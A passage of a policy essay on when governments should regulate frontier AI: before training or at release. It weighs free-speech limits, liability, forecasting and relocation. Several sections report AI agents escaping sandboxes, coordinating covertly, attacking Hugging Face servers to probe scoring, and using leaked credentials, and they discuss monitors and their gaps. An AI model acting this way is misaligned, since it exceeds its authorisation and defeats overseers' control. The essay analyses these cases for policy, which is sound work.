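A lab could also argue that a permit system violates the First Amendment. The Supreme Court said in 2011 that creating and spreading information is speech. A lab chooses the texts a model learns from and shapes how it answers, much as an editor shapes a newspaper. On this view, requiring a permit for training is a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak. Courts presume such rules to be unconstitutional.

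The nearest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The ruling isn't binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place.

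Unlike Bernstein's code, which other mathematicians could read and discuss, a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as text. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the law targeted what the program did. A rule about the size, security and containment of a training run similarly doesn't depend on any message. Courts would probably uphold it if it served an important public interest and restricted no more speech than necessary.

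It is also uncertain whether a model's output is legally speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were protected. The parties later settled, so no higher court reviewed the point. The Supreme Court has also not decided whether training is protected.

Whether an approval requirement would survive a free speech challenge may depend on the conditions a regulator attaches. A requirement to keep a model off the internet during training would probably survive. A refusal because officials disliked a model's political opinions would almost certainly be struck down. Rules on dangerous knowledge fall in between, because testing whether a model can explain how to make a weapon means examining what the model says.

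If training counted as speech, a permit system would also have to meet procedural requirements. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system and held that a censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow a prompt decision by a court. A permit that took effect if the agency did not respond within 30 days, as the FDA's does, would meet the requirement for a quick decision. The Frontier Act would put the burden of proof on the secretary, but its limits on judicial review of provisional orders would be harder to defend.

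## The argument for acting early

People who want public control before release usually rely on three premises. The first is that a model can do serious harm before anyone outside the lab can use it. The second is that the threat of paying damages does too little to prevent that harm. The third is that the money a lab has already committed makes the lab harder to stop later. The premises are independent, so a person could accept the first and still oppose any limit on how labs raise money.

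### Harm before release

The best evidence for the first premise is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model it never intended to release drove most of the attack. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using versions with fewer safeguards than customers get. It ran many copies of the model as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but all could reach a shared service for installing software. The agents used this service to leave each other messages and found flaws in it that let them reach the internet.

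Many of the agents had been stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already worked out the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had found them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

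Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment but accepted free access to its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had to use AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they say these agents are often unreliable, so their counts are approximate.

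The behaviour began in training. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the staff who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A rule that applied at release would not have covered the model on any of these dates or afterwards.

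The incident of 20 September, in which an agent reached a public chatbot from a training environment, did much less damage. The agent was trying to find out who wrote a blog post. After the chatbot answered a test question, the agent sent it 18 more, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The monitoring system raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically, as it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

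Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI suspended their access to the model. None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, so they are better evidence for the premise about when harm can occur than for any estimate of how bad it could be.

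Theft can lead to the same harm. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, points out that thieves can still take a model that a lab has found too dangerous to release. Its example, the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA, is not ideal because Meta had already shared the weights with selected researchers. But weights can be copied quickly. At two bytes per parameter, the hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters would take up 2 terabytes, which an intruder could send over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. By comparison, OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's internal networks for six days in July before a security alert led staff to them.

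### Whether better containment would be enough

The strongest objection is that these were failures of containment, which security rules could address without limiting training. OpenAI's findings give this considerable support. When the company gave the model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, its tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

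Poor instructions may have contributed to another incident. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. According to OpenAI, the institute thought one possible cause was that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet.

Cotra replies that trying only to secure the test environments is a "losing battle". She told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that a lab can strengthen its defences, but its agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they still have the same motives. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI similarly called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. One of the training runs behind the model had rewarded agents for searching for hidden files and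 probing the network, and they had done so more and more often.

The September incident is harder to explain this way, because the training already penalised what the agent did. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. It then had teams of agents attack its strengthened systems, and the agents still escaped from isolated environments and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed these flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding from its monitors.

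The objection is probably right about the July attack. A binding rule requiring labs to isolate and monitor every test would very likely have prevented it, at a modest cost. But that rule would have to apply during training and testing, so the objection is not a reason to wait until release. The objection is also less convincing for future models. If a lab couldn't show that its defences would hold against its next model, a strict security rule would make it postpone training that model.

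### What liability can deter

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the American economist Steven Shavell asked when a society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should set safety rules beforehand. He identified four factors:

- **Knowledge.** Companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks and the cost of reducing them, which favours liability.
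- **Ability to pay.** A company that could cause more harm than it can pay for has too little reason to be careful, which favours regulation.
- **The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Victims may not know who harmed them, or may be unable to prove it, which also favours regulation.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts are needed only when harm leads to a claim, while regulators must check everyone, which favours liability.

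Shavell concluded that most serious risks call for some liability and some regulation. For frontier labs, the factors that favour liability are weaker than usual. OpenAI knew more about its models than any regulator did, but it did not connect its own agents to an attack until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. There are also only a few frontier labs, so checking all of them would cost little compared with the harm they might do.

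An AI company has a considerable chance of escaping a lawsuit over harm its agents cause. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible, and it found out only because OpenAI told it. OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of them might never have traced the activity to OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the breach would raise questions about liability, although Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. Even if he is right, a claim would still be possible, because a company can be negligent without malice.

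Ability to pay matters most for a catastrophe. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of harm:

Expected harm = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Expected liability = 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

Suppose the lab could halve the risk by spending $3 billion on better safeguards. This would spare the public an expected $5 billion of harm, but save the lab only $500 million in expected liability. If the lab considered only money, it would not buy the safeguards. If victims had only an even chance of winning in court, the lab's saving would fall to $250 million.

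A lab with a high market value could still be unable to compensate the victims of a disaster. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, but most of a lab's value comes from the profits investors expect it to make, and a disaster would probably destroy those expectations. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, $131.7 billion in June 2026, are a better guide to what victims could collect. Liability works much better for smaller harms. A large lab could easily pay for all the damage from an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so it has a financial reason to prevent the next one.

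### Insurance and shareholders' liability

Legislators could try to close the gap with compulsory insurance. An insurer that had to cover the full $1 trillion would charge the lab in the example at least $10 billion, and might cut the premium by $5 billion if the lab bought the safeguards. The lab would then have a good reason to spend the $3 billion.

Finding an insurer that could pay would be difficult. American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of roughly $1.1 trillion at the end of 2024, and they need it for hurricanes, fires and car accidents. The United States faced the same difficulty with nuclear power. Reactor owners' compulsory insurance and a shared pool together provide only about $16 billion per accident, and the law caps the owners' liability at that amount.

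Another option is to make shareholders cover a company's unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings, as the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). In the example, the lab would leave $900 billion unpaid, and an investor with 15% of the shares would owe $135 billion. A company as large as Amazon might be able to pay that, and it would look closely at the lab's safety before investing. Careful investors might then sell to people with few assets, or to foreigners whom an American court could not easily reach. A milder version of this rule applied to American national banks until the 1930s, when shareholders could lose their investment and owe up to the face value of their shares as well.

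Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, suggested in a 2024 paper that when a lab causes a small accident, courts should also punish it for the large one it risked. Suppose the same carelessness has a 20% chance of causing a minor incident. To make the lab bear the missing $9 billion of expected liability, a court would have to award $45 billion after the minor incident (0.2 × $45 billion = $9 billion), which the lab could pay. But the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the actual loss, so a court could normally award less than $100 million in punitive damages for an incident that did $10 million of damage.

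These remedies would make labs more careful, but they would leave much of the largest risks uncovered, and none would help if a disaster left no working courts. They also don't remove the need to act early, because an insurer or a liable shareholder would want to inspect the lab before it trained a dangerous model, just as a regulator would.

### How commitments weaken later control

The third premise resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but it is about money more than knowledge. Suppose the hypothetical model, which costs $210 million to train, would earn $300 million after all other costs and expose the public to an expected $150 million of harm. Before training, the net gain is $90 million, less than the harm, so a regulator weighing the two should refuse. After training, the lab can't recover the $210 million, so the regulator would compare the full $300 million with the harm and should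 let the lab use the model. The decision changes even though the model is equally dangerous before and after training and nobody has pressured the regulator.

Debt adds to the effect because a lab must earn money to repay it. Anthropic's computing payments average about $35 billion per half-year from September 2026. If a regulator stopped its training for six months, serving more customers would cover part of those payments. But Anthropic ordered the capacity expecting better models and faster growth, and its lenders relied on the same expectation. A long stop might lead to a default, which would hurt Broadcom and several large banks. All of them would press the regulator to let training resume.

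Politicians can also come to depend on the investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, though he added that other investment would have partly replaced it. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", according to Quartz. He meant that so much money makes it very hard for societies to restrain the technology.

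Direct evidence that investment has this effect on politicians is more limited. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that when Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", he talked about staying ahead of China. The governor of Texas halted new grid connections although the state had courted the industry, but he left existing data centres running. That fits a modest version of the premise, in which governments can still restrain new projects but rarely interfere with what companies have already built.

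### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI's conduct in 2026, when it had enormous computing bills to pay, is the best evidence against the third premise. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the September incident, the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. Later that month it shelved the planned October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to The Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

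However, OpenAI itself decided when to stop, what to fix and what evidence would justify starting again. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in its systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Even if OpenAI shelves a release, it can still use the model internally.

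The pauses also lasted only days or weeks, and each followed an incident. A shorter pause costs less and gives rivals less time to catch up. These pauses show that a heavily committed lab can stop, but not whether it would stop for six months because of a danger that had not yet appeared, or whether it would obey a regulator's order to stop.

### Who wants development slowed or stopped

Amodei made the best-known call for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Amodei did not ask for a halt, and Anthropic went ahead with its share sale two months later. In an earlier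 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had compared governments to a slow, ponderous creature that others struggle to rouse in time. Such slowness is a reason to start on rules before anyone is sure they are needed.

Cotra wants rules that "are enforced uniformly and fairly". One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack on Hugging Face a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Before any of these incidents, the Centre for Future Generations had gone further and wanted governments to define which systems are too risky to develop, and to require safety guarantees before a lab develops others.

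Other people want development to stop. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked labs in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading lab paused. In October 2025 the institute organised a broader statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task). The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

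Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the strictest controls. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue for an international ban and suggest that nobody be allowed to own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. The cluster in the hypothetical run has 100,000. They expect a sufficiently capable model to escape control and kill everyone, and they say nobody knows how to prevent this. If they are right, liability is irrelevant and security rules would fail. But the case for a ban is much weaker than the case for supervised training if such a model is easier to control than they think.

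### Which measures the premises support

The risk of harm before release most directly supports security rules. Regulators could require labs to isolate their training systems, monitor every agent, protect the weights and report escapes, without taking a view on how large models should be. The case for requiring approval before training also depends on the claim that a lab's defences may not be good enough for its next model and that the lab should not be the only judge of this. OpenAI's experience in September makes that claim fairly plausible for reinforcement learning on the most capable models, but it is harder to defend for an ordinary pre-training run in which the model has no tools.

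The weakness of liability supports making rules in advance, but it doesn't determine when they should apply, because a test before release would also reduce the risk of a disaster that the lab could not pay for. The case for applying rules earlier depends on the evidence of harm during development. The weakness of liability also supports one financial measure, requiring a lab to have insurance or liable shareholders before it trains a very large model. This requirement would be meant to make investors bear more of the risk without limiting how much they could invest.

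Among the reasons for acting early, only the effect of past commitments supports limiting how much finance a lab can raise. It also supports deciding about a training run before the lab has paid for it. But a cap on borrowing would be crude, since it would restrict the computing that serves customers as well as the computing that trains models. A regulator could instead require new compute contracts to suspend or reduce a lab's payments whenever a public body stopped its training. Some of Anthropic's commitments already depend on regulatory approvals, so suppliers are used to such conditions. They would charge more for the added risk, but the lab would have less to lose by obeying an order to stop.

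## The argument for waiting until release

Someone can accept that a model might do harm inside a lab and still want governments to wait to regulate it until the lab is ready to release it. People who take this view usually make four claims. Nobody can tell beforehand which project will be dangerous, so early rules will mostly stop safe ones. Delay deprives the public of large benefits. Only today's leading labs can easily afford to comply. And if one country restricts its labs, money and talent will move to another.

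### Predicting what a model will be able to do

Labs can predict one result of a training run quite accurately. This is the loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The constants depend on the data and the design, so each lab fits its own. With the constants used here, the hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 1.80. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would take four times the compute and lower the loss to about 1.78. A regulator couldn't tell from either figure whether the larger model could carry out a cyberattack.

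Particular abilities are harder to predict, partly because many tasks take several steps. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, it finishes fewer than one task in 1,000. At 90% it finishes 12%, and at 97% it finishes 54%. The model improves gradually, but its score on a test that counts only finished tasks stays near zero and then rises steeply.

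*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that loss predicts a model's average score across many tasks. Scores on single tasks are much less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found no predictable relationship in most cases, although better methods might find one. A regulator cares about a few specific abilities, so predicting the average does not help much.

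A model's abilities also depend on its training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can perform quite differently. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) suggests this is because loss corresponds to ability only among models trained on the same mix of data. A regulator who knew a run's compute but not its data could therefore predict rather little about the model's abilities.

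Forecasts are improving. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave small models part of the answer to each problem, so that even weak ones scored above zero. They then fitted a single curve to compute and help together. In simplified form:

Accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

C is the logarithm of the model's compute, H is the amount of help, the βs are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for a larger model without help. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, the researchers forecast the score of a 10²³ FLOP model on school mathematics problems to within 3 percentage points. The usual method's forecast was 13 points too low. Across three benchmarks and several families of models, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

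That is a considerable advance, but 10²³ FLOP is a thousandth of the American legal threshold, and school mathematics is not a dangerous ability. The method also needs correct answers or a stronger model to supply the help, so forecasting whether a model could design a weapon might require someone to write out how to design one.

Other methods forecast less far ahead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a technique that predicts whether an ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute as those already trained. To apply it to the hypothetical 35-day run, a lab would first have to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, costing about $52 million. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports forecasts made during training, using an early sign inside the model. But these forecasts are of induction heads, mechanisms that copy patterns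 from earlier in a text and are far simpler than skill at hacking.

Outsiders are at a further disadvantage. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that public records seldom link a model's abilities to the resources behind it, and that many of the observations come from a few sources. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that experiments on whether a model helps people do harm can take months, while new models appear much faster. A regulator without access to the lab's own results would have little basis for refusing a training run.

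### The cost of false alarms

Suppose labs propose 100 projects and 5 are dangerous. An early test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones. A regulator who relied on it would stop 4 of the dangerous projects, miss the fifth, and also stop about 28 safe ones.

Suppose a regulator's test stops about seven safe projects for each dangerous one, and each safe project would bring society $1 billion. The regulator then does more good than harm only if stopping a dangerous project prevents a net loss of more than about $7 billion. A catastrophe would easily exceed that. But if only one project in 1,000 were dangerous, the same test would stop about 375 safe projects for each dangerous one, and the threshold would rise to about $375 billion. Nobody knows the true proportion of dangerous projects, and much of the disagreement about early approval comes from different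 guesses about it.

Evaluating models during training would reduce false alarms. Suppose inspectors tested all 100 models partway through, with a test that caught 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. On average, they would stop 4.5 dangerous projects and fewer than 5 safe ones. The labs would already have spent money on each run, but far less than the cost of a finished model.

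Such a test may not work so well. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that abilities are hardest to judge during training, and that some may be indeterminate until it ends. Post-training can then change a model's performance without further pre-training, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a law that applied only to models with known dangerous abilities would give labs a reason not to look for those abilities.

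These are good reasons to test a model several times, and to require the tests whatever the lab expects to find, but weaker reasons to wait for release. A lab can test the model after pre-training and again before its staff start using it, and both tests may take place months before release.

### What delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues against delaying superintelligence. He considers only the interests of people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

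About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all those deaths, a year's delay would reduce expected deaths among people now alive only if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. This rough calculation assumes enormous medical benefits that arrive at once, and it leaves out future generations. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* acknowledges, in a version posted online, that other important factors would have to be considered.

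Bostrom's advice on timing closely fits the argument for waiting until release. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

Two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reach a more cautious result about deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back. Each year without one makes society more confident that none will come. When the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch once:

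N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the yearly gain, where N and O are the outputs of the new and old technologies. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The discount rate is ρ, the growth rates are g_N and g_O, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output.

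In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a new technology initially has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster arrives at a rate of 5% a year, and a sector using the technology then has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back to the old one. Output grows at 2.6% a year with the new technology and 2% with the old, and the discount rate is 4%. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 8.4%, and the new technology produces 112.7 for every 100 the old one produces. A sector where the damage would equal its output should switch, because it gains 12.7 a year against an expected loss of 10.5. A sector with twice that damage should wait, because its expected loss is 27.5. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

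If the new technology grows at 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the possible damage grows along with the technology's abilities.

Different assumptions can reverse this result. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that if the damage stays constant as the technology improves, faster progress should speed up adoption. The main paper finds the same when damages are small. It adds that faster adoption may also be best if rules can prevent misuse in other ways.

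The most important assumption is that society learns about the danger simply by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that people discover harms only by using the technology. Suppose AI brings $1 billion of benefits in each of two periods, has a 40% chance of causing $3 billion of damage per period, and money in the second period counts for 90% as much. Full use in the first period has an expected loss of $200 million, but it reveals whether the damage is real, so society can stop if it is. The second period is then worth an expected $540 million, which more than covers the first-period loss. If society can't stop, full use loses an expected $380 million over both periods.

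Both papers model the use of a technology, not its financing or training. If all harm came from use, a government could wait until release and still follow Acemoglu and Lensman's advice, by letting labs train freely and then opening up one sector at a time. Gans's argument is also weaker before release, because the public learns very little from a model kept inside a lab.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, cover development as well as deployment, and allow for learning both by waiting and by scaling up. They assume that scaling up is irreversible and that the company takes more risk than society would choose. In their model, the regulator gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows, by capping how much the company can scale up in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives.

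Such a speed limit on training might let each model use up to four times the compute of the one before, which would keep it within the range of the fourfold forecasts described above. But to set the ideal limit, the regulator has to work out how fast it would go if it ran the lab itself, and compute is an imperfect measure of what the lab is scaling up. A badly chosen limit could lose most of the benefits that Bostrom and Gans worry about losing.

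### Whether early rules protect large labs

Compliance usually costs small companies proportionately more. In a 2016 survey-based study, *Scale Matters*, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that banks with less than $100 million in assets spent 8.7% of their non-interest expenses on compliance, compared with 2.9% for banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. Nuclear licensing can cost far more. The reactor company NuScale spent over $500 million preparing to apply for design approval, which it received in 2020.

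If compliance cost a lab $20 million a year, a company with $70 billion of revenue would spend about 0.03% of that revenue on it, while a new lab that had raised $1 billion would spend 2% of that money every year.

Legislators can exempt small companies by setting a high threshold, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion in yearly spending. At the frontier, the price of compute is already a much greater barrier than paperwork. But the exemption ends just when a new lab becomes a serious competitor. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties, and by setting deadlines for regulators so that a newcomer doesn't run out of money while it waits.

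Rules don't always favour the leader, either. The economist Ariel Dora Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first company to seek American approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device waited about 34% longer than those that followed. The first company had to explain an unfamiliar product, and later ones benefited from what the regulator had learned. If AI worked the same way, today's leading labs would face the longest reviews.

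Waiting until release doesn't remove the burden of regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan concluded that a 2025 Texas bill on the use of AI might have required a company to write an impact assessment because it used a language model to draft a job advertisement. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of liability for products already on the market. Rules on use can also burden thousands of companies, while rules on training apply to only a handful.

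Rules on use can also shut out competitors. In July 2026 Dean Ball predicted that the Trump administration would eventually discourage the use of freely downloadable Chinese models by creating legal risk around them. The investor David Sacks objected that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open source competition", Transformer reported. Their dispute was about finished models rather than training.

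### What could move abroad

A lab can't move all its resources equally fast.

| Resource | Time needed to move | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Days | Investment restrictions, such as the American ones on China |
| Staff | Months | Visas, families and the attraction of other labs nearby |
| Chips | Weeks or months | Export licences and the need for a powered site |
| Data centres | A year or more to build a replacement | Land, grid connections and long leases |

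Bitcoin mining shows how quickly computing can move. China had about 44% of the world's mining power in May 2021, when its government began to shut miners down. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, China's measured share was near zero by July, and the United States had 35% by the end of August. Some Chinese miners had gone into hiding, and the country's share was back to about a fifth in September. However, mining machines work independently, while a training cluster needs fast connections between its chips and a great deal of power in one place. Miners also faced a ban, which is a much stronger reason to leave than a duty to report or protect a model.

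Limits on research funding have had less dramatic effects. From 2001 the US government restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern found in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) that American output fell 35% to 40% below the expected level, mostly in the first two years or so. Output later recovered, partly because scientists at leading American universities worked with colleagues abroad.

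An AI company can move its staff quickly if it owns few chips. The Chinese start-up behind the AI agent Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, after taking American investment. It relied on other companies' models, so it had no large training cluster to leave behind. The move did not entirely free it from Chinese oversight, since in January 2026 Chinese officials began to review its sale to Meta.

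Frontier labs have talked about leaving a jurisdiction more often than they have done so. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California during the review of the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied having such plans and accepted the attorneys general's conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI have also stayed in San Francisco under California's safety law, but complying with it costs them so little that this is weak evidence of how labs would respond to stricter rules.

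Labs in China are a different concern because they would gain from an American delay even if nobody moved. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. On that estimate, a 30-day review would use up about a seventh of the lead if it delayed every release by the full 30 days, and a six-month pause would use up most of it. The loss might be smaller if, as American officials say, Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models, because delaying those models would then slow the Chinese labs too.

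A shortage of chips limits how fast Chinese labs could take advantage of a US pause. In leaked remarks, DeepSeek's chief executive said he expected the shortage of Chinese chips to last at least three years. Transformer put Huawei's expected production for 2026 at 750,000 chips, to be divided among all Chinese AI companies. It also reported that OpenAI planned to use about eight times DeepSeek's total effective compute just to run its automated research "intern". Kimi K3 was nevertheless a sign that Chinese labs were catching up, so the United States can't assume that its lead will survive a long pause.

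Concentrated supply also makes it harder for a lab to escape regulation by moving abroad. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines that TSMC uses. If the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands attached the same safety conditions to their exports, a lab would gain little by moving to a country that depended on those chips. A common rule for selling to American and European customers would have a similar effect. China could still decline to take part, and it will depend less on foreign chips as its own industry grows. An agreement with China would address this, but each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

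### Who wants rules only on use

The Trump administration has adopted the argument about competition as official policy. In a December 2025 order, Trump wrote that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as quoted by Hindustan Times. His administration made Anthropic suspend access to a finished model, but it has not asked for control over training.

Some investors oppose rules on development more consistently. In November 2024 the founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and the leaders of Microsoft published *AI for Startups*, a joint statement that favoured regulating the application and misuse of AI. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and would lose money if rules on training slowed those companies. This financial interest is a reason to check the firm's claims about small companies, but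 it doesn't make the claims wrong.

The view does not follow party lines. Florida's Republican attorney general wants a court to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. But an AI bill proposed by the state's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, died in the Florida House in 2026 after the speaker sided with Trump and said regulation should be left to the federal government.

### Which early powers the argument rules out

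The difficulty of predicting a model's abilities is an argument against refusing a training run because of what the model might learn to do. It is a stronger argument against blocking a lab's founding or first funding round because its models may be dangerous, since even less evidence is available at that stage. It hardly affects the case for requiring a lab to announce the run or protect the weights, or for a power to refuse a run because the lab failed a security inspection, since none of these requires a forecast of the model's abilities.

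The objection to delay applies to anything that slows development, including limits on borrowing and electricity as well as prior approval. But a lab that gives notice while it waits for its chips loses no time. A security rule delays only a lab that isn't ready to meet it, and that delay may be worthwhile.

Every early duty, even registration, has some fixed cost, so the concern for small companies applies to all of them. That concern is mainly a reason to set high thresholds and keep forms simple. The risk of relocation depends more on who imposes a rule than on when it applies. A single American state that required approval before training might well lose labs to its neighbours, but a condition on the sale of advanced chips would still apply in most places a lab might move to.

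None of the four claims is a reason to delay hiring experts or learning how to test models. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock believe that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its harms, but they still want governments to build this capacity early. They argue that if governments begin "only once risks and benefits are unmistakable", it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. A government that waits until release without preparing would have to rely on people who had never examined a dangerous model to judge its first one.
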